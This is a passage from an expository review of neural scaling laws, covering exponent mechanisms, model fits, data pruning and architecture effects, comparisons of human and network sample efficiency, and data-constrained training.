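Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. They varied the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. With little superposition, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss depended on how often the rest occurred. The exponent therefore depended on the distribution of features, as in the theories of the previous section. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for many distributions. It depended on the distribution again when the frequency of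 features fell faster than about the −1.5 power of their rank. Token frequencies fall roughly as the −1 power of rank, which would put language models in the range where the exponent is close to 1.

In four families of language models, the fitted exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, and the overlaps between the vectors for different tokens shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these measurements support an interpretation of the output layer but don't identify why the whole network's loss scales as it does.

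The third mechanism depends on depth, the number of layers. If every layer makes a similar correction with its own independent error, averaging over ℓ layers makes the squared error proportional to 1/ℓ. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found some support for this in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The middle layers changed the representation of 99.6 per cent of tokens by similar small amounts. In deeper models the changes were smaller, roughly proportional to 1/ℓ.

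The alternative is that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps. In toy networks with such a path, the loss fell with depth ℓ roughly as 1/ℓ early in training and as 1/ℓ³ after long training. A depth exponent of 1 could therefore also result from incomplete training. The changes made by neighbouring layers in Pythia were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. For a given N, the loss from these two mechanisms is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, so this part of the loss falls as N^(−1/3). Combined with an exponent of 1/3 for data, this gives a compute exponent of 1/6.

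### Fits to three families of models

Liu and Gore first fitted the losses with the exponents held at their predicted values, then let the exponents vary as a check. The table gives the results of the check.

| Exponent for | Predicted | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 | – | – |
| Data | 0.33 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Width | 1 | – | 0.87 ± 0.06 | – |
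| Depth | 1 | – | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – |
| Parameters | 0.33 | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The values are close to the predictions, but the width exponent for Chinchilla is two standard errors below its predicted value, and the parameter exponent for Farseer is three below. The true uncertainty is larger than the standard errors in the table. The study of depth fitted nearly the same formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and got a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01, while the fit in the table used 235 runs. The two estimates differ by several standard errors, mainly because the fits left out different runs.

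The fits to the compute-optimal loss can't establish that the exponent is 1/6, because the floor was free to vary. With the exponent fixed at 1/6, the curve explains 99.95 per cent of the variation among seven Chinchilla budgets and 99.5 per cent among 18 Farseer budgets. But over seven budgets evenly spaced across three orders of magnitude, a curve with an exponent of 0.2 and its own floor would explain 99.9 per cent of the variation in an exact 1/6 curve.

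Liu and Gore call their proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification. They expect the sum of three terms to be accurate only for large, well-trained models, and they excluded the least-trained runs. The Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the effects of width and depth well. In the Farseer models, width is always proportional to depth, so the two effects cannot be separated.

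### Fixed or data-dependent exponents

If the three mechanisms are right, the data mostly affect the floor and the coefficients. But *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts different data exponents for two collections of text, 0.185 and 0.141, and its experiments match those predictions. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be true at different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the data early on, while the predictions are still spread over many tokens, and approach 1/3 later, as the predictions become peaked. Part of the gap between the exponents comes from measuring the smaller ones as slopes of the total loss, which includes the floor.

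Barkeshli and colleagues found a larger data exponent for walks on a random graph and for text generated from pairs of tokens than for web text. This seems to count against a universal exponent, but the softmax mechanism may not apply to the two artificial datasets, because their correct predictions are much less peaked than those in ordinary text. The average entropy is about 2.6 nats per step on the graph and 5.4 nats per token in the text generated from pairs.

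A better test would use artificial sources with equally low, exactly known entropy, designed so that data-based theories predict a different exponent for each. Text sampled from a language model could serve, because the model's probabilities determine its entropy. Researchers could train the same network on each source with the same optimiser and schedule. Exponents that all approached 1/3 would support fixed exponents, while lasting differences that followed the sources' statistics would support the data-based theories. Increasing the data a hundredfold would divide the excess loss by 4.6 for an exponent of 1/3 and by 3.6 for an exponent of 0.28, a difference that is easy to measure when the entropy is known.

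Another test would separate the effects of training time and the amount of unique text. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps limits current models more than the amount of unique text. If so, training repeatedly on a large and varied collection should keep lowering the loss on new text along nearly the same curve. If the amount of unique text is the limit, the loss should stop falling early.

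Either test would need enough training runs to tell the candidate exponents apart. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) derives the smallest difference in exponents that any method could detect in a given dataset. It studies power laws in cities and animals, and finds that many available datasets are too small to distinguish between theories. A similar calculation could show how many training runs are needed.

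### Choosing the training examples

Changing only the training examples can change the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, with inputs below it labelled 0 and inputs above it labelled 1. After n random examples, the cut-off lies in a gap of width about 1/n. Most new examples fall outside the gap and add no information, so the error falls only as 1/n. If each new example were instead chosen from the middle of the gap, its label would halve the gap. Twenty chosen examples would then narrow the gap about as much as a million random ones, although the set of possible functions is the same.

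In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to data pruning, which means discarding the less useful examples from a dataset before training. They first analysed a single artificial neuron learning to imitate another. When data was plentiful, the most useful examples were those close to the boundary between the two labels. When they kept a fixed fraction of the examples, the error fell exponentially at first and then returned to the usual power law. When they kept a shrinking fraction as the dataset grew, the error continued to fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept.

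The exponential curve counts only the examples that remain after pruning. In the cut-off example, a dataset needs about a million random inputs before one is likely to fall in a gap a millionth wide, so the error still falls only as a power law in the number of examples collected. Selecting examples also takes compute, which a plot of error against pruned dataset size leaves out.

An imperfect ranking of the examples also restores the power law. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a second neuron whose weights pointed slightly away from the correct direction. When the two directions were 10 degrees apart, keeping less than 24 per cent of a large dataset gave no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46 per cent.

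In experiments with image networks on three datasets, pruning the training data gave curves steeper than a power law over the range tested. Most existing ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the researchers' own method could discard about 20 per cent of it without loss of accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods based on scoring individual examples generally fail when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less, the range needed to beat the power law.

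*Data Curation Through the Lens of Spectral Dynamics* (Zhang and Du, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using the spectral theory of learning, in which a network learns strong directions in the data before weak ones. A fixed rule for selecting data can strengthen some directions, but once the network has learned them, the exponent returns to its old value. The paper gives only a proof sketch of this claim. A rule that kept changing to favour the directions not yet learned could raise the exponent, but the ideal version would require perfect knowledge of what the network has learned.

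For language models, better data selection has so far looked more like a change in the coefficient. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared selection methods by training more than 500 models. Choosing text that resembled the test questions matched the accuracy of a strong existing method with about half the compute, and the reduction was between 1.8-fold and 2.8-fold across the range tested. Larger models also did best with less strict filtering, whereas the exponential curve of Sorscher and colleagues requires stricter selection as the dataset grows.

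### Changing the dataset

In another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models with the same architecture on seven programming languages. For each language they used ten model sizes and six amounts of data. Python had the largest exponents for both parameters and data, and Rust's were notably smaller.

Python also had the highest floor of the seven, and Rust had one of the lower ones. If a small exponent indicated complexity, Rust would be more complex than Python, but Yang and colleagues infer from the floors that Python is more complex. The fits could account for part of the pattern, since overestimating the floor makes the exponent too large. These results are evidence that the dataset affects the exponent, but independently measured floors would make that evidence stronger.

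*gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) studies the same question with artificial languages. It generates datasets from grammars of varying complexity and uses the compression program gzip to measure how predictable each dataset is. More complex grammars produced text that was harder to compress, and the scaling law changed with compressibility.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025), a much larger comparison, used more than 6,000 saved models to study how the loss on one dataset changes with the loss on another. The training data had the largest effect, while transformers and a quite different architecture called Mamba gave nearly identical curves. Because the comparison leaves out compute, these similar curves do not establish that the two architectures have the same scaling exponents. If the excess losses on two datasets both fall as powers of compute, a plot of one against the other shows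 only the ratio of their exponents, so an architecture that doubled both exponents would leave the plot unchanged.

### Changing the architecture

The clearest evidence that the model space affects the exponent comes from networks that predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates these forces with it but does not change its energy. Some architectures can represent only functions that obey this rule, while others have to learn it from examples. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), architectures with more symmetry built in tended to have much larger exponents on the same task.

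Removing useless functions from the model space can therefore make learning scale better. The effect seems too large to come only from reducing the number of dimensions. For example, a molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, and ignoring rotations removes three of them. In Sharma and Kaplan's formula, the exponent would rise only from 4/60 to 4/57, or from 0.067 to 0.070. The architectures also differ in how they process information and how easily they train, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer functions.

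Better architectures could also raise the exponents for language. Liu (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, suggests designing layers that build on one another's results instead of averaging similar corrections. His most optimistic estimate is that this change, combined with improvements in training and representation, could raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to 1/2.

The exponent also depends on whether a network learns its own features. Bahri and colleagues found a worse exponent when the features were fixed and training adjusted only the last layer. A network trained this way can reach fewer functions than one in which every layer can change, so if a larger model space simply meant slower learning, fixed features should have given the better exponent.

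The spectral theory suggests a reason. In the earlier example, a target that depends on weak, widely separated directions in the prior had an exponent of 0.25. If training rearranged the features so that the relevant directions came first, the exponent could rise to 0.5 with the same dataset and architecture. This argument uses a simplified linear model, and it doesn't predict how much feature learning helps in a large language model.

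### Pairwise statistics and capabilities

A sceptic can argue that even a correctly measured exponent contains little information about what a network has learned. In Maloney and colleagues' model, the learning curve depends on the data only through the covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. The network's features are random, so it does not need to learn a useful representation. Meaningless data with the same covariance as real photographs would produce the same curve in this model. On this view, pairwise statistics are enough to explain the power law, but capabilities must come from deeper structure that the exponent does not reveal.

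This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from an exponent. It is a weaker explanation of the curves for language, because pairwise statistics are not the only source of power laws. In Michaud and colleagues' odd-or-even tasks, the average loss followed an approximate power law even though no single bit was correlated with the answer.

Text provides further evidence. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula depends partly on how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the context gets longer, which is a property of whole passages. Barkeshli and colleagues estimated that the floor was 2.2 nats lower for web text than for text generated from pairs of successive tokens. A model that used only how often one token follows another would miss most of this difference, although pairs of more distant tokens might account for some of it.

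The loss is a better guide to a model's capabilities than the exponent. A model that gets close to the lowest possible loss on web text must have learned much more than which tokens follow each other. Two models can have the same exponent but quite different losses, and only the one with the lower loss needs to have learned longer patterns in the text.

### What the exponent bounds

A data exponent limits how much there is to learn from the data. An ideal learner's total excess loss equals the predictive information in the text, and any other learner's total is larger. The predictive information therefore cannot grow faster than a learner's total excess loss.

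With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366, doubling the text adds at most 55 per cent more structure in the long run. With Liu and Gore's exponent of 1/3, the limit is 59 per cent. The earlier estimate of 30 gigabytes for the structure in Chinchilla's training text is also an upper limit.

A large exponent therefore shows that the learnable structure grows slowly, but it may grow slowly even when the exponent is small. The limits also depend on the fitted floor. If that floor is higher than the true entropy of text, for example because the network cannot use very distant context, this calculation leaves out some of the text's structure.

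No similar limit applies to the model space. A network could represent any number of additional functions without changing its learning curve, as long as its prior and training method rarely select them.

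## What it means to say that people learn from less data than networks

A language model trains on far more text than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime, so people appear to be much better learners. How much better depends on what counts as data, what the learner must do with it, and what the learner knew at the start.

### Defining sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. Measuring it requires specifying the task, the level of performance, the unit of data and the starting point.

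*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) compared people with a network on a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people needed about 3,000 action inputs on average to finish the game once. A network trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, needed about 4 million. By this measure, the people were about 1,300 times as sample-efficient, but they already knew what ladders and fire were, while the network started with no knowledge of the world.

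The starting point can be any of these:

| Starting point | What the network does | Similar human case |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Learns all its weights from random values | A newborn learning to see and speak |
| After long training | Adjusts its trained weights to acquire a further skill | A teenager learning to drive |
| Examples in a prompt | Uses the examples without changing its weights | An adult following a worked example |

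A trained model may need only a few examples in a prompt, because it can draw on what it learned in training. The trillions of tokens in a training set are mostly a measure of the data needed to learn from scratch. It would be misleading to compare them with the 20 hours of practice that a teenager needs to learn to drive (Patel, 2026, *The data black hole at the center of AI*), because by the age of 16 the teenager has also been awake for roughly 85,000 hours. Including those hours makes the human total more than 4,000 times larger.

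Sample efficiency is also different from compute efficiency, because a learner can save data by doing more computation with each example. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, illustrates this with AlphaZero, which he says trained on 40 million games against itself. Suppose a new version learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest internally. It would need 400,000 times less outside data but train on the same total number of games. Byrnes thinks the 40 million games would still matter for understanding how such a system learns.

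The amount of data used in reinforcement learning of language models also depends on what is counted. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, according to Patel. A thousand attempts at one problem are one data point if we count problems and a thousand if we count attempts.

### Counting words and sensory signals

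Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by age 18, in line with his figure of about 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of the most advanced models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times his figure for a person, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

A child also sees, hears and touches things, and vision alone could make the human total much larger. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured how much information the retina's output cells send to the brain. They showed guinea pig retinas films of natural scenes, each repeated 60 to 100 times. They counted differences in a cell's response between repeats as noise, and the remaining variation as information about the film. The average for each type of cell was between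 6 and 13 bits per second. A guinea pig retina has roughly 100,000 output cells, which together would send about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many, so it would send nearly 9 million. These totals treat every cell as independent, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. Their estimate and the one from the guinea pig experiments both use about a million nerve fibres and imply roughly 2 bits per electrical pulse. They differ because Zheng and Meister assume 50 pulses per second in each fibre, a rate that requires particularly strong stimuli, while the guinea pig cells averaged between 3 and 8. *The restless brain* gives even lower figures, with a million bits per second leaving the retina and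 only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex.

At the other extreme, Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about 1 bit because it is largely predictable from the surrounding text. Their estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to about 50 for recognising objects. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, these rates include only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard.

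The rate of behaviour may also leave out what people learn without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Learning this change perfectly would take only about 2 bits, but that figure covers one simple statistic, and a child learns many others. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*).

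The table compares a 12-year-old with a network trained on 40 trillion tokens. It assumes the child has been awake for 200 million seconds, or about 12.7 hours a day. At 4 characters per token and 1 bit per character, the network's text contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The visual rows count only one eye, because both eyes see mostly the same scene.

| What counts as the child's data | Rate | Total by age 12 (bits) | Network's data divided by child's |
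|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 2,000 words per hour | 6 × 10⁸ | 260,000 |
| Distinctions that affect behaviour | 10 bits per second | 2 × 10⁹ | 80,000 |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10⁴ bits per second | 2 × 10¹² | 80 |
| Signals leaving the eye, low estimate | 10⁶ bits per second | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.8 |
| Signals leaving the eye, from the guinea pig data | 9 × 10⁶ bits per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.09 |
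| Signals leaving the eye, upper limit | 10⁸ bits per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.008 |
| Signals in the eye's light-sensitive cells | 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0005 |

The ratio changes by a factor of about 500 million between the first row and the last. The network has had 260,000 times as much data as the child if only words count, but the child has had 2,000 times as much as the network if every signal in the light-sensitive cells is included.

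Most of the visual signal probably contributes little to learning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2026) gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen, whose view barely changes from one moment to the next. Much of the signal may also be random detail, as Finzi and colleagues found for small images. The learnable structure in a child's visual experience would be a better measure than the raw number of bits, but it is much harder to estimate.

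### Data points in a scaling law

Scaling laws do not solve the problem of units, because their form is the same whatever counts as a data point. Suppose we count passages of 1,000 tokens instead of single tokens. This divides D by 1,000, and dividing B by 1,000^β keeps the data term of the Chinchilla formula, B / D^β, unchanged. With the refitted constants, B falls from 2,085 to 166, while the exponent and every predicted loss stay the same.

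The ratio of data to parameters depends on what counts as one data point. Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or one 1,000-token passage for every 50 parameters. We can't use either ratio to work out how many data points a brain should need for each of its synapses, the connections between neurons.

A 2021 forum discussion considered how much data a network with 10¹⁵ parameters, a rough guess at the size of the brain, would need. On a graph of published scaling laws, the best ratio of tokens to parameters appeared to be about one to one, which suggested that the network would need 10¹⁵ data points. One participant replied that a data point could equally be everything the model processes in one pass, or about 1,000 tokens. That definition would reduce the estimate to 10¹² data points. A scaling law describes how changes in data, parameters and loss are related, so two systems can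 follow the same law with very different ratios of data to parameters.

Another participant suggested measuring data by how long the model runs during training, since multiplying that by the number of parameters gives the compute. Applying this measure to a brain requires deciding how long a single run takes. Neurons fire about once a second on average but can fire 250 to 1,000 times a second, so this choice alone can change the number of runs by a factor of up to 1,000.

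Counting passages instead of tokens does not affect a comparison between two learners of text, because it divides both totals by 1,000. The ratios in the table vary so much because each row counts a different kind of experience.

### Games without familiar cues

Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a game to test how much prior knowledge helps people play it. The game was larger than the one with the princess, and players had to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The versions looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

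| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths | Positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Background that disguises platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
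| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

People used the appearance of objects to guess the goal. In the original game, nearly all players reached the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 did. With all visual cues hidden, players moved almost at random and many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates the difficulty.

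To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, the researchers trained a network on versions of the smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, their locations or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the network, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. The researchers attribute the increase to the network's convolutional design, which builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The network therefore also had a prior, though a much weaker one than the players'.

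Prior knowledge explains part of the gap between people and the network. Without familiar textures in the smaller game, people needed 6,500 inputs instead of 3,000, while the network still needed about 4 million, so the ratio of network inputs to human inputs fell from about 1,300 to about 600. Hiding all the visual cues made people 11 times slower in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the smaller game, the ratio would still be about 120. The players would still have known that objects fall down and that the left arrow key usually moves a character left.

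Strong priors can also mislead people. In another game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Evolution and the genome

One response to the word counts is that evolution trained the human brain before birth. The usual objection is that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. It has about 3 billion bases of 2 bits each, so Zheng and Meister estimate that it can hold about 0.8 gigabytes, even if every base affected the brain independently. Recording the strengths of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 50 terabytes, so the genome cannot specify them one by one.

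Patel makes the same argument by comparing the genome with the most advanced models, which he estimates have roughly 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 10 terabytes. He suggests that evolution found something like good training settings and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training the parameters happens during a person's life.

The genome's size limits how many separate facts evolution could have stored in it. For a learner with unlimited compute, each bit of prior information shortens the description of what remains to be learned by at most one bit. For such a learner, the whole genome could replace at most 0.8 gigabytes of learned structure, while Chinchilla is estimated to have learned roughly 11 gigabytes.

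The genome could still encode good learning methods, because a short description can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. A short key makes the whole output of a cryptographic random number generator predictable, and the rules of rotation that helped networks predict the forces between atoms also take little space to write down. The genome argument therefore rules out a large inherited store of facts, but evolution could still account for much of people's sample efficiency.

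It would also be wrong to treat the combined experience of all our ancestors as one long training run. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction change the balance of traits only slightly in each generation.

### Learning with fewer senses

Another response is that children learn from sights and sounds as well as words. Patel estimates that counting sensory information would bring the total by adulthood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which is still well below a frontier model's training set. He also argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the extra sensory data cannot be what makes people smart. Byrnes makes the same argument about people who are both deaf and blind.

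Gwern is more cautious, writing that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but that their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens, but he gives no count for signed conversation, which is also language.

If blind children reach the same general level as sighted ones, that level does not require the visual signals in the table. Sample efficiency depends on how much data a learner needs, so this is a good reason to leave the visual rows out when measuring the efficiency of general learning. Other sensory experience may still be necessary, since people who are both deaf and blind learn from touch and from the results of their own movements, neither of which a text-only model has.

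### Learning a further skill

Comparing people with networks should be fairer once both have had a long education. Patel argues that networks still need far more data then. He says that, for each skill, at least hundreds of human experts write examples, explain their reasoning and set marking criteria. An educated person does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. This is a stronger argument than comparing total word counts, because evolution and childhood cannot explain why a trained model would need so much extra data.

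The amount of data developers use is only an upper limit on what a model needs. A company that sells a model to millions of people may pay for a thousand examples even if a hundred would give most of the benefit. The required level of performance also matters, since a student who can write a working program has not reached the reliability expected of a commercial product.

Gwern argues that networks learn about as well as people from small amounts of data when the comparison is fair. The examples include networks learning an unfamiliar language from a book, networks trained on about as much text as a child encounters, and experiments comparing the vision of a transformer with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving a trained model and an experienced programmer the same manual for an invented programming language and the same practice problems.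 The model could learn by changing its weights or by reading the manual in its prompt, and the two methods might give very different results.

### Byrnes and Knoche on driving

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's entire training is unfair, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours with little instruction. If one existed, he says, somebody would already have used it, because using it would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now.

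He concludes that the brain can do things that no existing algorithm can, even when given the same data. He also expects human-level AI to need relatively little compute, but he bases this mainly on his estimates of how much computation the brain performs.

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (Knoche, 2026) argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. Knoche sees the 30 hours a person spends learning to drive as adaptation after roughly two decades of earlier training. He accepts that some ideas are missing, especially about how to train a model of the world that a network can keep updating and apply in new places. But he doesn't expect the missing methods to differ much from current ones, and he thinks they will require more compute.

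He finds it plausible that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than 1,000 times the memory of the computers in current Tesla cars, which he gives as one reason companies have not built it. Byrnes rejects the idea that memory or compute is the obstacle.

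Patel argues from the Chinchilla formula that even infinitely many parameters would not close the gap. An experiment could test part of the disagreement more directly by giving a network many years of varied experience and then 30 hours of driving practice. If the network learned to drive, that would be evidence against Byrnes's claim about existing algorithms, but a failure would support the claim only if the network were large enough, since Knoche attributes part of the gap to the small models that fit in a car.

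## Whether a larger network could learn from as little data as a person

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that a network as large as the human brain would still not learn as efficiently as a person. Size is a possible explanation for why people need so little data, because larger networks usually reach a given loss with fewer examples. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, while Patel estimates that the most advanced language models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, a network would have to be about 20 times larger than these models to match the brain.

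### Synapses and parameters

Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that people often take neuroscience results to mean at least thousands of parameters per synapse. The brain would then be at least 20,000 times larger than Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model. But Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapse strengths would fill about 50 terabytes. The model's parameters would fill 10, so measured by storage the brain is only five times larger.

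The high estimate also implies that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. Gwern finds this hard to believe, given how much knowledge GPT-3 contains. But a much lower estimate would suggest that brains waste most of their synapses. Artificial networks and brains both seem to have spare capacity. Developers can shrink trained networks by large factors, and brains can survive the loss of an entire hemisphere early in life.

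Byrnes accepts that the argument from size is coherent, but he doesn't believe it. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. If he is right, we can't use a synapse count to place the brain on a transformer's scaling curve.

### Letting the number of parameters go to infinity

Patel's argument avoids the exchange rate by giving the network as many parameters as it could use. At the compute-optimal split of the Chinchilla formula, the parameter term A / N^α is β/α times the data term B / D^β, so

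excess loss = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

As N goes to infinity, the parameter term vanishes. The network can then reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, for which

B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of data gives

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The floor, both coefficients and the compute budget have all cancelled out, so the saving depends only on the two exponents.

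| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 8 |

Patel rounds this to a factor of about 10 and estimates the human advantage as thousands-fold to millions-fold. Even if the advantage were only a thousandfold, an infinitely large network would need more than 100 times as much data as a person.

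Most of the saving comes from the first few enlargements. The next table uses the refitted constants and starts from a compute-optimal model.

| Parameters multiplied by | Data divided by | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| No limit | 7.1 | No limit |

Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would therefore reduce the data about fourfold.

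The saving in data is larger if the starting model is small relative to its training data. Developers often train such models because they cost less to run, sometimes using 2,000 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted constants, an infinitely large network could match a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens using 80 billion tokens, about 175 times less data. Those 80 billion tokens are still 400 times Patel's figure of 200 million for a person.

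Letting model size and data interact doesn't increase the saving. Videau and colleagues' formula raises the sum of the two terms to a further power, but that power also cancels, so the saving depends on the exponents inside the brackets. In Maloney and colleagues' model, those exponents are both 1, and an infinitely large network saves only a factor of 2 in data.

### Outside the conditions of the fit

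Gwern replies that the Chinchilla formula describes one way of training, chosen to save compute rather than data. He thinks extrapolating it gives at most a loose lower limit on how efficiently networks can learn. The formula is based on training runs that made a single pass over at least 5 billion tokens, with ordinary regularisation (measures that discourage a network from memorising its training data) and model sizes fairly close to the compute-optimal one. Patel's calculation extends it to networks of unlimited size.

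Experiments with small datasets show that the formula can overestimate or underestimate the loss. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks for one pass over 100 million tokens, and the loss rose from 4.87 nats with 72 million parameters to 5.30 with 1.4 billion. The formula implies that extra parameters never raise the loss.

The formula can also predict too high a loss. With the refitted constants, it gives 4.29 nats for an infinitely large network that reads 100 million tokens once. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 3.80 for a network of 1.8 billion parameters after one pass over 100 million tokens, and 3.37 after four passes. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokens differ from Hoffmann and colleagues', but it shows that the formula isn't a reliable lower limit on the loss at this scale.

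Xu and colleagues also tested whether the parameter and data terms add. If they do, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount at every model size. In their experiments, with repeated passes and training settings tuned for each case, larger models gained more. They propose a formula, SoftQ, in which model size and data interact. They fitted it to datasets of 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses at 400 million. Its typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

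### Repeating the same text

When text is scarce, the simplest way to use more compute is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes soon became much less useful. They described this with an "effective" amount of data that rises towards a ceiling as the number of passes grows.

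In that description, extra passes never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that they can. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds a penalty to the Chinchilla loss:

penalty = P × R × N / U

Here R is the number of passes after the first, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model size or halving the text doubles the penalty. Increasing the weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1 reduced P by about 70 per cent.

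The best use of extra compute may then be a larger model and fewer passes over the data. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the optimum under the Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated tokens as new, was 700 million parameters and 10 passes. Under Lovelace and colleagues' most detailed formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. They trained both models, and the larger had a loss of 2.88 nats and the smaller 3.02.

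### Heavier weight decay and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of web text, also Patel's figure for a person. With ordinary weight decay, the loss eventually rose as they added passes over the data or parameters to the model. They then tuned the weight decay, step size and number of passes for each model size. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value.

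With these settings, larger models always did better. For N billion parameters, the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

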